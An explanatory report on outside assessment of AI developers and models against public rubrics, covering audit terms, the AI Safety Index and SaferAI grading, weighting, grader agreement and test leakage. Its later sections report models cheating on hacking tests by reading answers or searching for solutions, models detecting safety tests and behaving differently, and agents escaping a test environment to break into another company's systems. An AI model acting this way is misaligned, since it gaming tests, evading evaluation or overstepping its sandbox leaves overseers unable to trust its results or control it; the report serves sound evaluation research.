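# Independent assessment of AI systems against public rubrics, and what the published summaries should disclose

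## What an outside assessment is and who reads its results

In an outside assessment of an AI system, people who do not work for the company that builds it (the developer) examine the system or the company. These assessors increasingly work from a rubric, which is a public, written set of criteria with a scale and a description of what earns each score. They often give the developer a long confidential report and the public a short summary. Most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect it, so the summary may be the only independent evidence they see.

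Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define in *Frontier AI Auditing* as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They point out that cars, company accounts and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than frontier AI does.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Evaluation is measurement, such as counting how often a chatbot invents legal citations. Verification establishes whether a developer's claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any work that includes either activity. An audit normally does both, against criteria set in advance by a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy.

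A November 2026 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows what verification can add. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published a report on the risks of its systems, with a section on AI that automates AI research. METR compared that section with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A test score could not have settled that question because the dispute was over how to interpret the evidence.

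People use "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that it did not yet exist as of December 2025, though they counted one METR review as an early example at the lowest of their four assurance levels (stated degrees of confidence in an assessor's conclusions). Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit. Readers who see the word in a press release can therefore infer very little about what the assessor did.

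"External testing" can be just as vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists three jobs that outsiders do. They confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results, they test the same safety claims with their own methods, and they contribute expertise or labor to the developer's own testing. The Forum says this third job has less to do with judging the developer's claims, but a developer that received only this kind of help can still truthfully report outside involvement.

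An outside assessment differs from a developer's own testing mainly in who has a reason to want a good result. Internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do, but their employer also wants to release those systems, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers had missed and then fixed.

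### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Calder runs a chatbot called Wren, and an assessor called Northgate sets out to assess it. All three are invented.

Northgate starts by publishing a rubric. One criterion is how reliably Wren refuses to help people commit fraud, scored from 0 to 4. To earn a 2, Wren must refuse at least 95% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones, in which the user hides the purpose. A 3 requires 98% and 85%, respectively. Northgate will also score how far Calder does what it tells customers it does, which is to have staff review every user's report of harm within 48 hours.

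The two sides then agree on access. Northgate gets three weeks, an account with no message limit, the log of user reports from the past six months, and interviews with two members of Calder's safety team.

For the fraud criterion, Northgate runs an evaluation. It writes 400 test items, each a single request to Wren, and disguises half of them. For the other criterion, it runs a verification, drawing 300 entries from the log and comparing the time of each report with the time of its review.

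Wren refuses 198 of the 200 plain requests (99%) and 141 of the 200 disguised ones (70.5%), so it scores a 2. Of the 59 disguised requests that Wren answered, 52 used the same wording trick. Calder's staff reviewed 261 of the 300 reports in the log on time (87%), so the claim about "every" report is false. Each of these conclusions, with its evidence, is a finding.

Northgate writes a full report for Calder's executives and board that includes all 400 test items, Wren's replies and the exact wording of the trick. Calder has ten days to correct errors and to ask for redactions, meaning the removal of specific content before anyone else reads the report. It asks Northgate to remove the wording of the trick, because anyone could copy it, and the 87% figure, which it considers commercially sensitive. Northgate agrees to remove the wording but keeps the figure.

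The four-page published summary gives the scores, the percentages, the number of test items and the terms of access. It also states that a single trick caused most of the failures and that Northgate has withheld its wording at Calder's request.

Real assessments follow roughly this order, but their terms vary a good deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write out before they answer. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies decided which of their non-public information could appear, and METR then published a joint report that none of them had the right to approve. Any of the four could have dropped out silently before clearing its information for release. Anthropic had more control over a second assessment, *Review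 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review drew on one internal document and gave Anthropic a veto over publication, though the company redacted nothing.

### What assessors examine, and how closely

Northgate assessed a product and a company. It could also have assessed the model underneath Wren, which is the trained network without Calder's instructions and filters. A result for one of these does not carry over to another, since a well-behaved product may be built on a model that would help with almost anything once someone removes the filters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with the normal filters in place, with the filters off, and with a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training to refuse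 harmful requests. Comparing the three shows how much of the safety comes from the filters and how much from the training. The tester with the most time had between two and three weeks.

A company's practices matter even when no customer uses the model. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of OpenAI's public products could not have covered the controls that failed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation from a study of one part.

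Assessments differ in how closely the assessor can look, as well as in what it looks at. The cheapest method is to score a developer from its public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this with weighted criteria. One company scored 10% on whether third parties replicate its tests, because its policy said only that it "may use additional external evaluators". The advantage of this method is that anyone with the same documents can check the score. But the score measures only what a company has written down, so Calder would have scored well for its 48-hour promise.

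An assessor with ordinary customer access can gather evidence about a system's behaviour without the developer's agreement. In 2025, METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no involvement from the companies. But an assessor with only this access cannot see systems that a developer keeps for its own use, or read a log like Calder's.

Some assessments require non-public information, and the developer decides how much of it the assessor can inspect. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had about as privileged access as any outsiders had been given up to then. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that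 was not already public.

### From face recognition to frontier models

Much of the early outside testing of AI dealt with narrower software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers only needed to be able to submit pictures. For hiring software, New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring employers who screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent bias audit and publish a summary of its results.

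Frontier models have a short record of outside assessment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. Assessors first worked inside a company's own systems in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the tools Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment, one in which outsiders get access like an employee's. After the Hugging Face incident, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host more of them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started work at Anthropic with this kind of access by mid-October.

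At the end of 2026, some outside assessment is common at the largest developers, but deep assessment is rare and new. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations recur across developers. Charnock and colleagues add that most outside evaluators still query models remotely. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, although Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no one has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

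### The readers of a summary

Readers of Northgate's four pages on Wren would want different things from them. An ordinary user can switch to another chatbot, or at least stop assuming that someone will look at a complaint within two days. A bank considering Wren for its website can demand a fix and a retest before it signs. If a customer later sues, the bank can also cite the assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care, a use that Brundage and colleagues expect to matter while the legal standards remain unsettled.

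Insurers need numbers to set a price. Some have excluded AI harms from coverage because they have so little data, and a refusal rate from a known number of tests would give them some to start with. Investors can ask whether the fraud finding could lead to lawsuits. Journalists can compare the 87% with Calder's advertising. A regulator can open an inquiry and, in some cases, obtain the full report.

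Calder's rivals also read the summary. They can test their own chatbots for the same weakness, which is good for everybody, but a more detailed summary might also reveal how Calder builds its products. Some readers want to commit fraud, and they now know that Wren has a weakness and that changing the wording exposes it.

Developers cite both of these last groups when they withhold information. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies, and the commercial reason can lead to a great deal being removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim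 of keeping it from other AI developers. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Attackers pose a harder problem, because the risk of helping them is often a sound reason not to publish. If Northgate prints the wording of the trick, any researcher can repeat the test in an afternoon and see whether Wren really fails, but so can any fraudster. If Northgate leaves the wording out, readers have to trust Northgate that the disguised requests were realistic, that 52 failures shared one cause, and, some months later, that Calder has fixed it. Exploit detail is content, like that wording, that makes a system easier to attack or misuse.

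Publishing the 87% figure would not help anyone commit fraud, and readers would lose a good deal without it. The number of test items and the length of Northgate's access are just as harmless. Whether to describe the type of trick in general terms, without the wording, is harder to judge. The description would let the bank run a rough check before buying Wren, but it would also spare a fraudster some of the work of finding the trick.

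## How a public rubric turns evidence into a grade

Before it ran any tests, Northgate published the refusal rates required for a 2, and Wren met them for fraud requests. Anyone who dislikes the result can dispute those thresholds or the test items. Most public rubrics for AI developers score things that are much harder to count, such as whether a company could stop a theft or would delay a dangerous launch. Those scores depend heavily on how the assessor words the rubric.

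### The parts of a rubric

Suppose Northgate wants to add a criterion on security, and its first draft reads "Calder has good security". Two competent graders could study the company for a week and give it a 1 and a 4 if one was thinking of customer records and the other of Wren's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of Calder's filters. The draft also leaves open whether a written policy counts as security and what standard counts as "good".

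A better draft covers only how well Calder controls who can copy Wren's weights. Northgate then specifies the evidence it will accept: the list of accounts with access on a day Northgate chooses, the access logs for the previous 90 days, and the report of any break-in attempt that Calder hired a security firm to make in the past year. Calder can use policy documents to explain this evidence but not to replace it. Northgate then describes each score.

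| Score | What Calder must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | No complete list of the people and programs that can copy the weights |
| 1 | A complete list |
| 2 | Everything for a 1, and logs that record every copy made in the past 90 days |
| 3 | Everything for a 2, and an outside firm tried to steal the weights in the past year; Calder fixed every serious flaw it found within 30 days |
| 4 | Everything for a 3, and nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval; the firm tried again after the fixes and failed |

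Two graders with the same logs should now reach the same score. But the rubric is rigid, so a company gets no credit for protecting its weights by a method Northgate didn't anticipate. Every company also learns which checks to prepare for.

Before Northgate asks Calder for the logs, it also has to decide what happens if Calder refuses. It could give a 0, which treats refusal like failure. It could drop the criterion and average the rest, but then Calder could raise its grade by withholding evidence of whatever it does worst. It could also print "not shown" and give no total, which is honest but will annoy readers who want a ranking.

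The last two parts of a rubric are the weights, which set how much each criterion counts, and the rule that combines the scores. The usual rule is a weighted average. An assessor can instead take the lowest score, so a company that fails one criterion fails overall, or the highest score, when two practices are alternative ways to meet the same goal.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies a rubric to whole companies. The Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, covers nine companies. It has 37 criteria, which the Institute calls indicators, in six domains:

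- Risk Assessment (6 criteria) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current Harms (9) covers results on public safety tests, privacy, and two new criteria, on serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
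- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers technical transparency, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and lobbying.

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public material such as system cards, research papers, policies and news reports. In April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps on subjects like whistleblowing and the testing of models for internal use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. xAI also did not answer, for the first time since the first edition.

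Seven reviewers received the evidence in grading sheets that put the companies side by side. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic's entry lists five kinds of test and DeepSeek's reads "Not Mentioned". The reviewers were the academics David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain.

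The sheets gave a one-line description of each letter grade. A B in Risk Assessment means robust tests, good validity, limited external review and "serious harms well-controlled". A D means fragmented tests, weak validity, no external review and poorly controlled harms. Each description combines criteria that can vary independently, so a company with robust tests but no external review fits part of the B and part of the D, and each reviewer has to decide which part matters more. The Institute deliberately left that decision to reviewers and set no weights for the criteria within a domain.

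It then converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on, and averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
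| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

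The numeric scores deserve more attention than the letter grades. Three companies share a C+ in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI had the highest score, 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to a C in 2026, though its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The 2.28 is a C in the 2026 report's table but a C+ in its text.

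The cause is a rounding rule. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, and in the table each company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. If the Institute had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral an F. Two of the Index's headline results, that no company got above a C+ and that three failed, therefore depend as much on the rounding rule as on the reviewers' scores.

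### Two rubrics for safety frameworks

Other groups have built rubrics for the Safety Frameworks domain alone. A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it will spot catastrophic risks from its models and what it will do about them. Only four companies had published one when researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a way to grade them. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria under three broad questions:

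- Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? (credibility, robustness)
- Will the company follow it? (feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible)
- Can outsiders confirm either of these? (transparency, external scrutiny)

The criteria are divided into 21 more concrete questions, such as whether the framework leaves a safety margin and whether safety staff are protected from interference by the product team. Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, this time including E. The grade descriptions cover how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort matches the stakes. The effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes" for a C and "not commensurate" for a D. Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real companies, and they concede that graders may struggle to tell the middle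 grades apart.

There are three suggested ways to apply the rubric. One is a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts. Another is a Delphi study, in which experts grade, read each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them and grade again. The third is an audit by people who can read confidential documents and interview staff, which is best suited to judging whether the company will follow its framework.

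The nonprofit SaferAI, by contrast, uses many narrow criteria that a grader can score from the document alone. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

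Every criterion uses the same scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the matter, 10 means it barely acknowledges it, and 50 means it has "a structured approach" with important gaps. Wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". For each of the 780 scores, SaferAI published the quotations it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. This makes its grades much easier to dispute than the Index's.

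| Company | SaferAI score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop such practices. To show that companies could do better now, they calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any rival on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%.

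SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 figures are no longer current. Anthropic's 34%, for example, was for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The Index's reviewers used SaferAI's criteria and evidence base but did their own grading. They gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks in 2026, although one reviewer wrote that the company's new policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". SaferAI's score is a percentage of an ideal and the Index's is a letter grade from a panel, and nobody has published a way to convert one into the other.

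### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose Northgate scores two companies from 0 to 4 on three criteria. Company A gets 4, 1 and 2. Company B gets 2, 3 and 3. With equal weights, A averages 7 ÷ 3 = 2.33 and B averages 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67, so B leads.

Now let the first criterion count for 0.6 and the others for 0.2 each:

- A: (0.6 × 4) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 3.0
- B: (0.6 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.2 × 3) = 2.4

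A now leads by more than B did before, though the evidence hasn't changed. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, the leader changes when the weight on the first criterion passes three sevenths, or about 0.43. No test can show whether the first criterion should have more weight than that. Many readers would say it should if it measures refusals to help with weapons and the other two measure paperwork.

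Weighting domains equally is still a choice, because it can give their criteria unequal weights. Each of the Index's domains counts for a sixth of the overall score. Existential Safety has four criteria and Information Sharing has ten, so a criterion counts for about 4.2% of the total on average in Existential Safety and 1.7% in Information Sharing. Nested weights can hide larger differences. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists SaferAI's criteria and their weights at that time. Covering the risks known from the literature counted for half of a group that made up 40% of a dimension weighted at 25%, or 5% of the total. Whether outside testers have the expertise to spot new hazards counted for only 0.5%, after four such multiplications.

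Alaga and colleagues gave their seven criteria no weights and advised against a single overall grade. Their example is a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else. It would not keep anyone safe, yet its plain average falls between a B and a C. As one possible remedy, they suggest multiplying the scores for their three broad questions, so that a low score on any of them pulls down the total. Company A would then score 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 and company B 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. They also multiply each score by a weight, but this scales every company's total by the same factor and so cannot change the ranking. To make one question count more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power.

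### Whether two graders would agree

A grade means little if another grader would have given a different one. Suppose two of Northgate's graders read the same 50 replies from Wren and mark each one as a pass (Wren refused) or a fail. Both pass the same 30 and fail the same 10, but they disagree about the other 10, so they agree on 40 of 50, or 80%.

That figure flatters them, because two people who mostly say "pass" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement that chance would produce, c:

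kappa = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If the disputed replies split evenly, each grader passed 35 of the 50, or 70%. Marking at random at those rates, both would pass a reply with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Statisticians often call this moderate agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

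Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything passes. If the graders had both passed 38 replies and both failed only 2, again with 10 disputed, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be about 0.17. For letter grades, weighted kappa treats an A against an F as a worse disagreement than an A against a B.

Disagreement on this scale could change Wren's grade. Wren refused 141 of 200 disguised requests, and a 2 requires 120. If graders dispute one reply in five, 40 of the 200 are in doubt, and Wren would lose its 2 if a stricter reading ruled out 22 of those previously counted as refusals. Northgate's best response is to look at what the disputed replies have in common. Perhaps Wren declined and then explained in general terms how such frauds work. The rubric should specify whether that counts as a refusal, and the graders should then mark a fresh batch.

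Neither the Index nor the SaferAI ratings include a kappa. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer chose a C or that half chose an A and half an F. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the criteria as they see fit and keeping their grading consistent. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until disagreements were "minimal". This may well have improved the scores, but it also removed the evidence of how much independent graders would have differed. To measure agreement, an assessor has to record the grades before anyone discusses them. This also applies to a Delphi study, where Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may drift towards the most prominent expert's view.

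### Documents, silence and the choice of criteria

Critics can fairly complain that these rubrics reward paperwork. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues report this but still scored the framework at face value. They accept that their method can also underrate a company that has sound practices but documents them poorly, and that it cannot identify inadequate commitments. For example, a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high.

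They defend this by arguing that a written commitment has value in itself, because outsiders can hold a company to it. That is persuasive as long as readers treat the score as a grade for commitments. The Index also considers conduct to some extent. For example, its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from criticising it. However, the Institute could not check what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were true.

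Another way around the problem is to score how the models behave. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a tracker launched in December 2026 compares models' behavior as autonomous agents and found large differences, with openly downloadable models doing worst. But testing a model cannot show whether its developer would listen to a worried employee, so such tests replace only part of a rubric for companies.

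The same F in the grade table can reflect either a lack of evidence or evidence of harm. DeepSeek got an F for Risk Assessment because it had published almost nothing to assess. xAI got an F for Current Harms after reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a mass scale.

The grading sheets also treat missing information inconsistently. If a company has published nothing about whether customers can retrain its model, the Institute presumes they cannot, which favours the company. On a set of six safety tests where lower scores are better, Alibaba's model has no result for one, so its average of 56.32 covers only the other five. That puts it just ahead of Google's model, which averages 57.70. A score above about 65 on the missing test would have put it behind Google's, and five of the seven other models with a result on that test scored higher than that. On whistleblowing,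 the reviewers disagreed. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

The argument for penalising silence is that companies choose what to disclose, and would do best to publish only good news if gaps didn't lower their grades. It is strong where a company could easily have answered, as with the survey, and weaker where the company works under different expectations. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones partly because their government relies more on binding rules and official standards, so the Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The Index also has a criterion for whether a company answered the survey, so a company that ignored it loses credit there and again wherever its answers would have helped. An assessor could avoid much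 of this by marking "no evidence" and "bad evidence" differently, even if both earn a 0.

The remaining complaint is that rubrics reflect their writers' opinions. The Institute gives existential safety its own domain, though it says the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. One criterion is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is more a political position than a safety practice. The panel also criticized military work, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that this criticism is the panel's assessment and does not prove that military use by itself makes a model unsafe. SaferAI has a different problem because it helped G42 write its framework and then ranked that framework third of twelve, a connection it disclosed.

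An assessor can borrow its criteria from someone else. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices from a British government paper, and found that none met more than 82% of them. Borrowed criteria still reflect their author's choices, but the Centre also put its spreadsheet online, so readers who disagree can enter their own scores and see how much the totals change.

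The Index's published figures allow a rough version of that check. Averaging the other five domains without Existential Safety raises Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI to a C+. The order of the nine companies stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, a hundredth of a point apart, might swap places. Someone who thinks the whole domain is speculation would therefore have good reason to dispute the leaders' letter grades, but very little reason to dispute the ranking.

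## Keeping tests valid when the criteria are public

Before the assessment began, Calder knew that Wren had to refuse 60% of disguised fraud requests to earn a 2, but not which 200 requests Northgate would send. Most assessors who test models against a public rubric likewise publish what they measure and how they score it, but keep the test items secret.

They do so because test items are a sample. The 200 requests stand in for the millions that fraudsters might write, and if Calder learned them in advance, it could train Wren to refuse those and nothing else. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

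The law matters less for some criteria than for others. Northgate's security rubric requires a second person to approve every copy of Wren's weights, and Calder can prepare for that only by introducing the approvals, which is what Northgate wants. But Northgate doesn't reveal which day it will ask for the list of accounts, because Calder could otherwise tidy the list the night before.

### How much a leak adds

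Suppose a system would pass 60% of all the items an assessor might write. A quarter of the items in the test have leaked, and the system passes every one of those. Its reported score is:

(0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.60) = 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70

If a share L of the items has leaked, a system that passes all of those and has a true pass rate of t will have a reported pass rate of L + (1 − L) × t. That is too high by L × (1 − t), so the error is largest for systems with the lowest true pass rates. With a 25% leak, a true rate of 20% is reported as 40%, and a true rate of 95% as just over 96%. If only one developer has the leaked items, its system with a true rate of 60% will be reported at 70% and rank above a rival's system with a true rate of 68%.

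The assessor rarely knows L, but it can write new items of the same kind and compare pass rates. Suppose the system passes 70% of 200 old items and 60% of 200 new ones. The standard error of that ten-point gap is about 4.7 points, so the gap is only grounds for suspicion. The new items might also be harder. Running both sets on a model that predates the test would help rule that out.

Calder could raise Wren's score with very little effort. Wren refused 141 of the 200 disguised requests and needed 170 for a 3, so it would have to memorise only 29 more refusals, and Northgate's full report gave Calder all 400 items. Of the 59 failures, 52 used the same wording trick, so a patch for that wording alone would take Wren to 193, or 96.5%. It is hard to call this cheating, since Calder ought to fix the problem. But that score on the old items would be almost no evidence of how Wren handles disguises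 that Northgate had not thought of, so Northgate needs new items for any retest.

### Ways to inflate a score

Developers can train a model on leaked test items by accident, because training data includes text from the web, where someone may have posted the items. In 2023, OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The BIG-bench files contain a marker string (often called a canary), a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, so developers can filter out any document that contains it. An outsider can also give a model the first part of the string. If the model completes it, the model has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string. Failing to find the string proves little, because someone may have copied the items without it.

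A stronger protection is to sequester the items, which means holding them where no developer can read them. Sequestered items can still leak during testing, because a closed model normally runs on its developer's servers and every item the assessor sends could end up in the developer's logs. The assessor can run the model on its own machines, get a contract that forbids the developer to keep the items, or rotate the items, retiring each one after a set number of uses. Rotation makes it harder to compare scores from one year to the next, so it helps to use some of the same items in both years.

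A developer can also tune a model to a test's format without seeing any of the test's items. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, warns that training on a test's format can raise scores, as training on its contents can. If all of Northgate's disguised requests came from supposed novelists, Calder could train Wren to turn novelists away. The remedy is to vary the formats and include harmless requests that look similar, so that a model that refuses everything loses marks.

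Some developers submit a different version of a model for testing than the one they release. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. It ranked second, while the version the public could download was later ranked 32nd. An assessor can guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the deployed ones. A cheaper check is to buy access as an ordinary customer after release and rerun a random part of the test.

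A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions and picking the best, even if none is better than the others. On a 200-item test, a system with a true pass rate of 60% will typically score within about 3.5 points of that. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and their scores vary independently, the best will score about 65% on average. Assessors should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many each developer made.

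Even if the tested and deployed versions are the same at first, they soon differ. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model, the software around it or its settings. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Automated monitoring would detect the changes.

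Models can also inflate their scores during a test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, in which finding a hidden string proves success. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test software's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating, a larger inflation than in the worked example above. Explicitly prohibiting cheating and threatening automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. It is safer to cut off the internet, keep the answers off the machine and read the transcripts afterwards.

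### When a model recognises the test

Secret items do not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's warning that newer models often can tell, and that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI supplements fixed tests with other methods, including monitoring models during training and internal use, simulating deployment, and running adversarial audits that try to bring out misbehaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

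A model that recognizes a test may do worse in it than in real use. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks where the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, and a false description pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might well push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

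*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models using a honeypot, a scenario that tempts the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." reduced that to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). These results are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite the apparent conflict, because the line also hints at what the test is for. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

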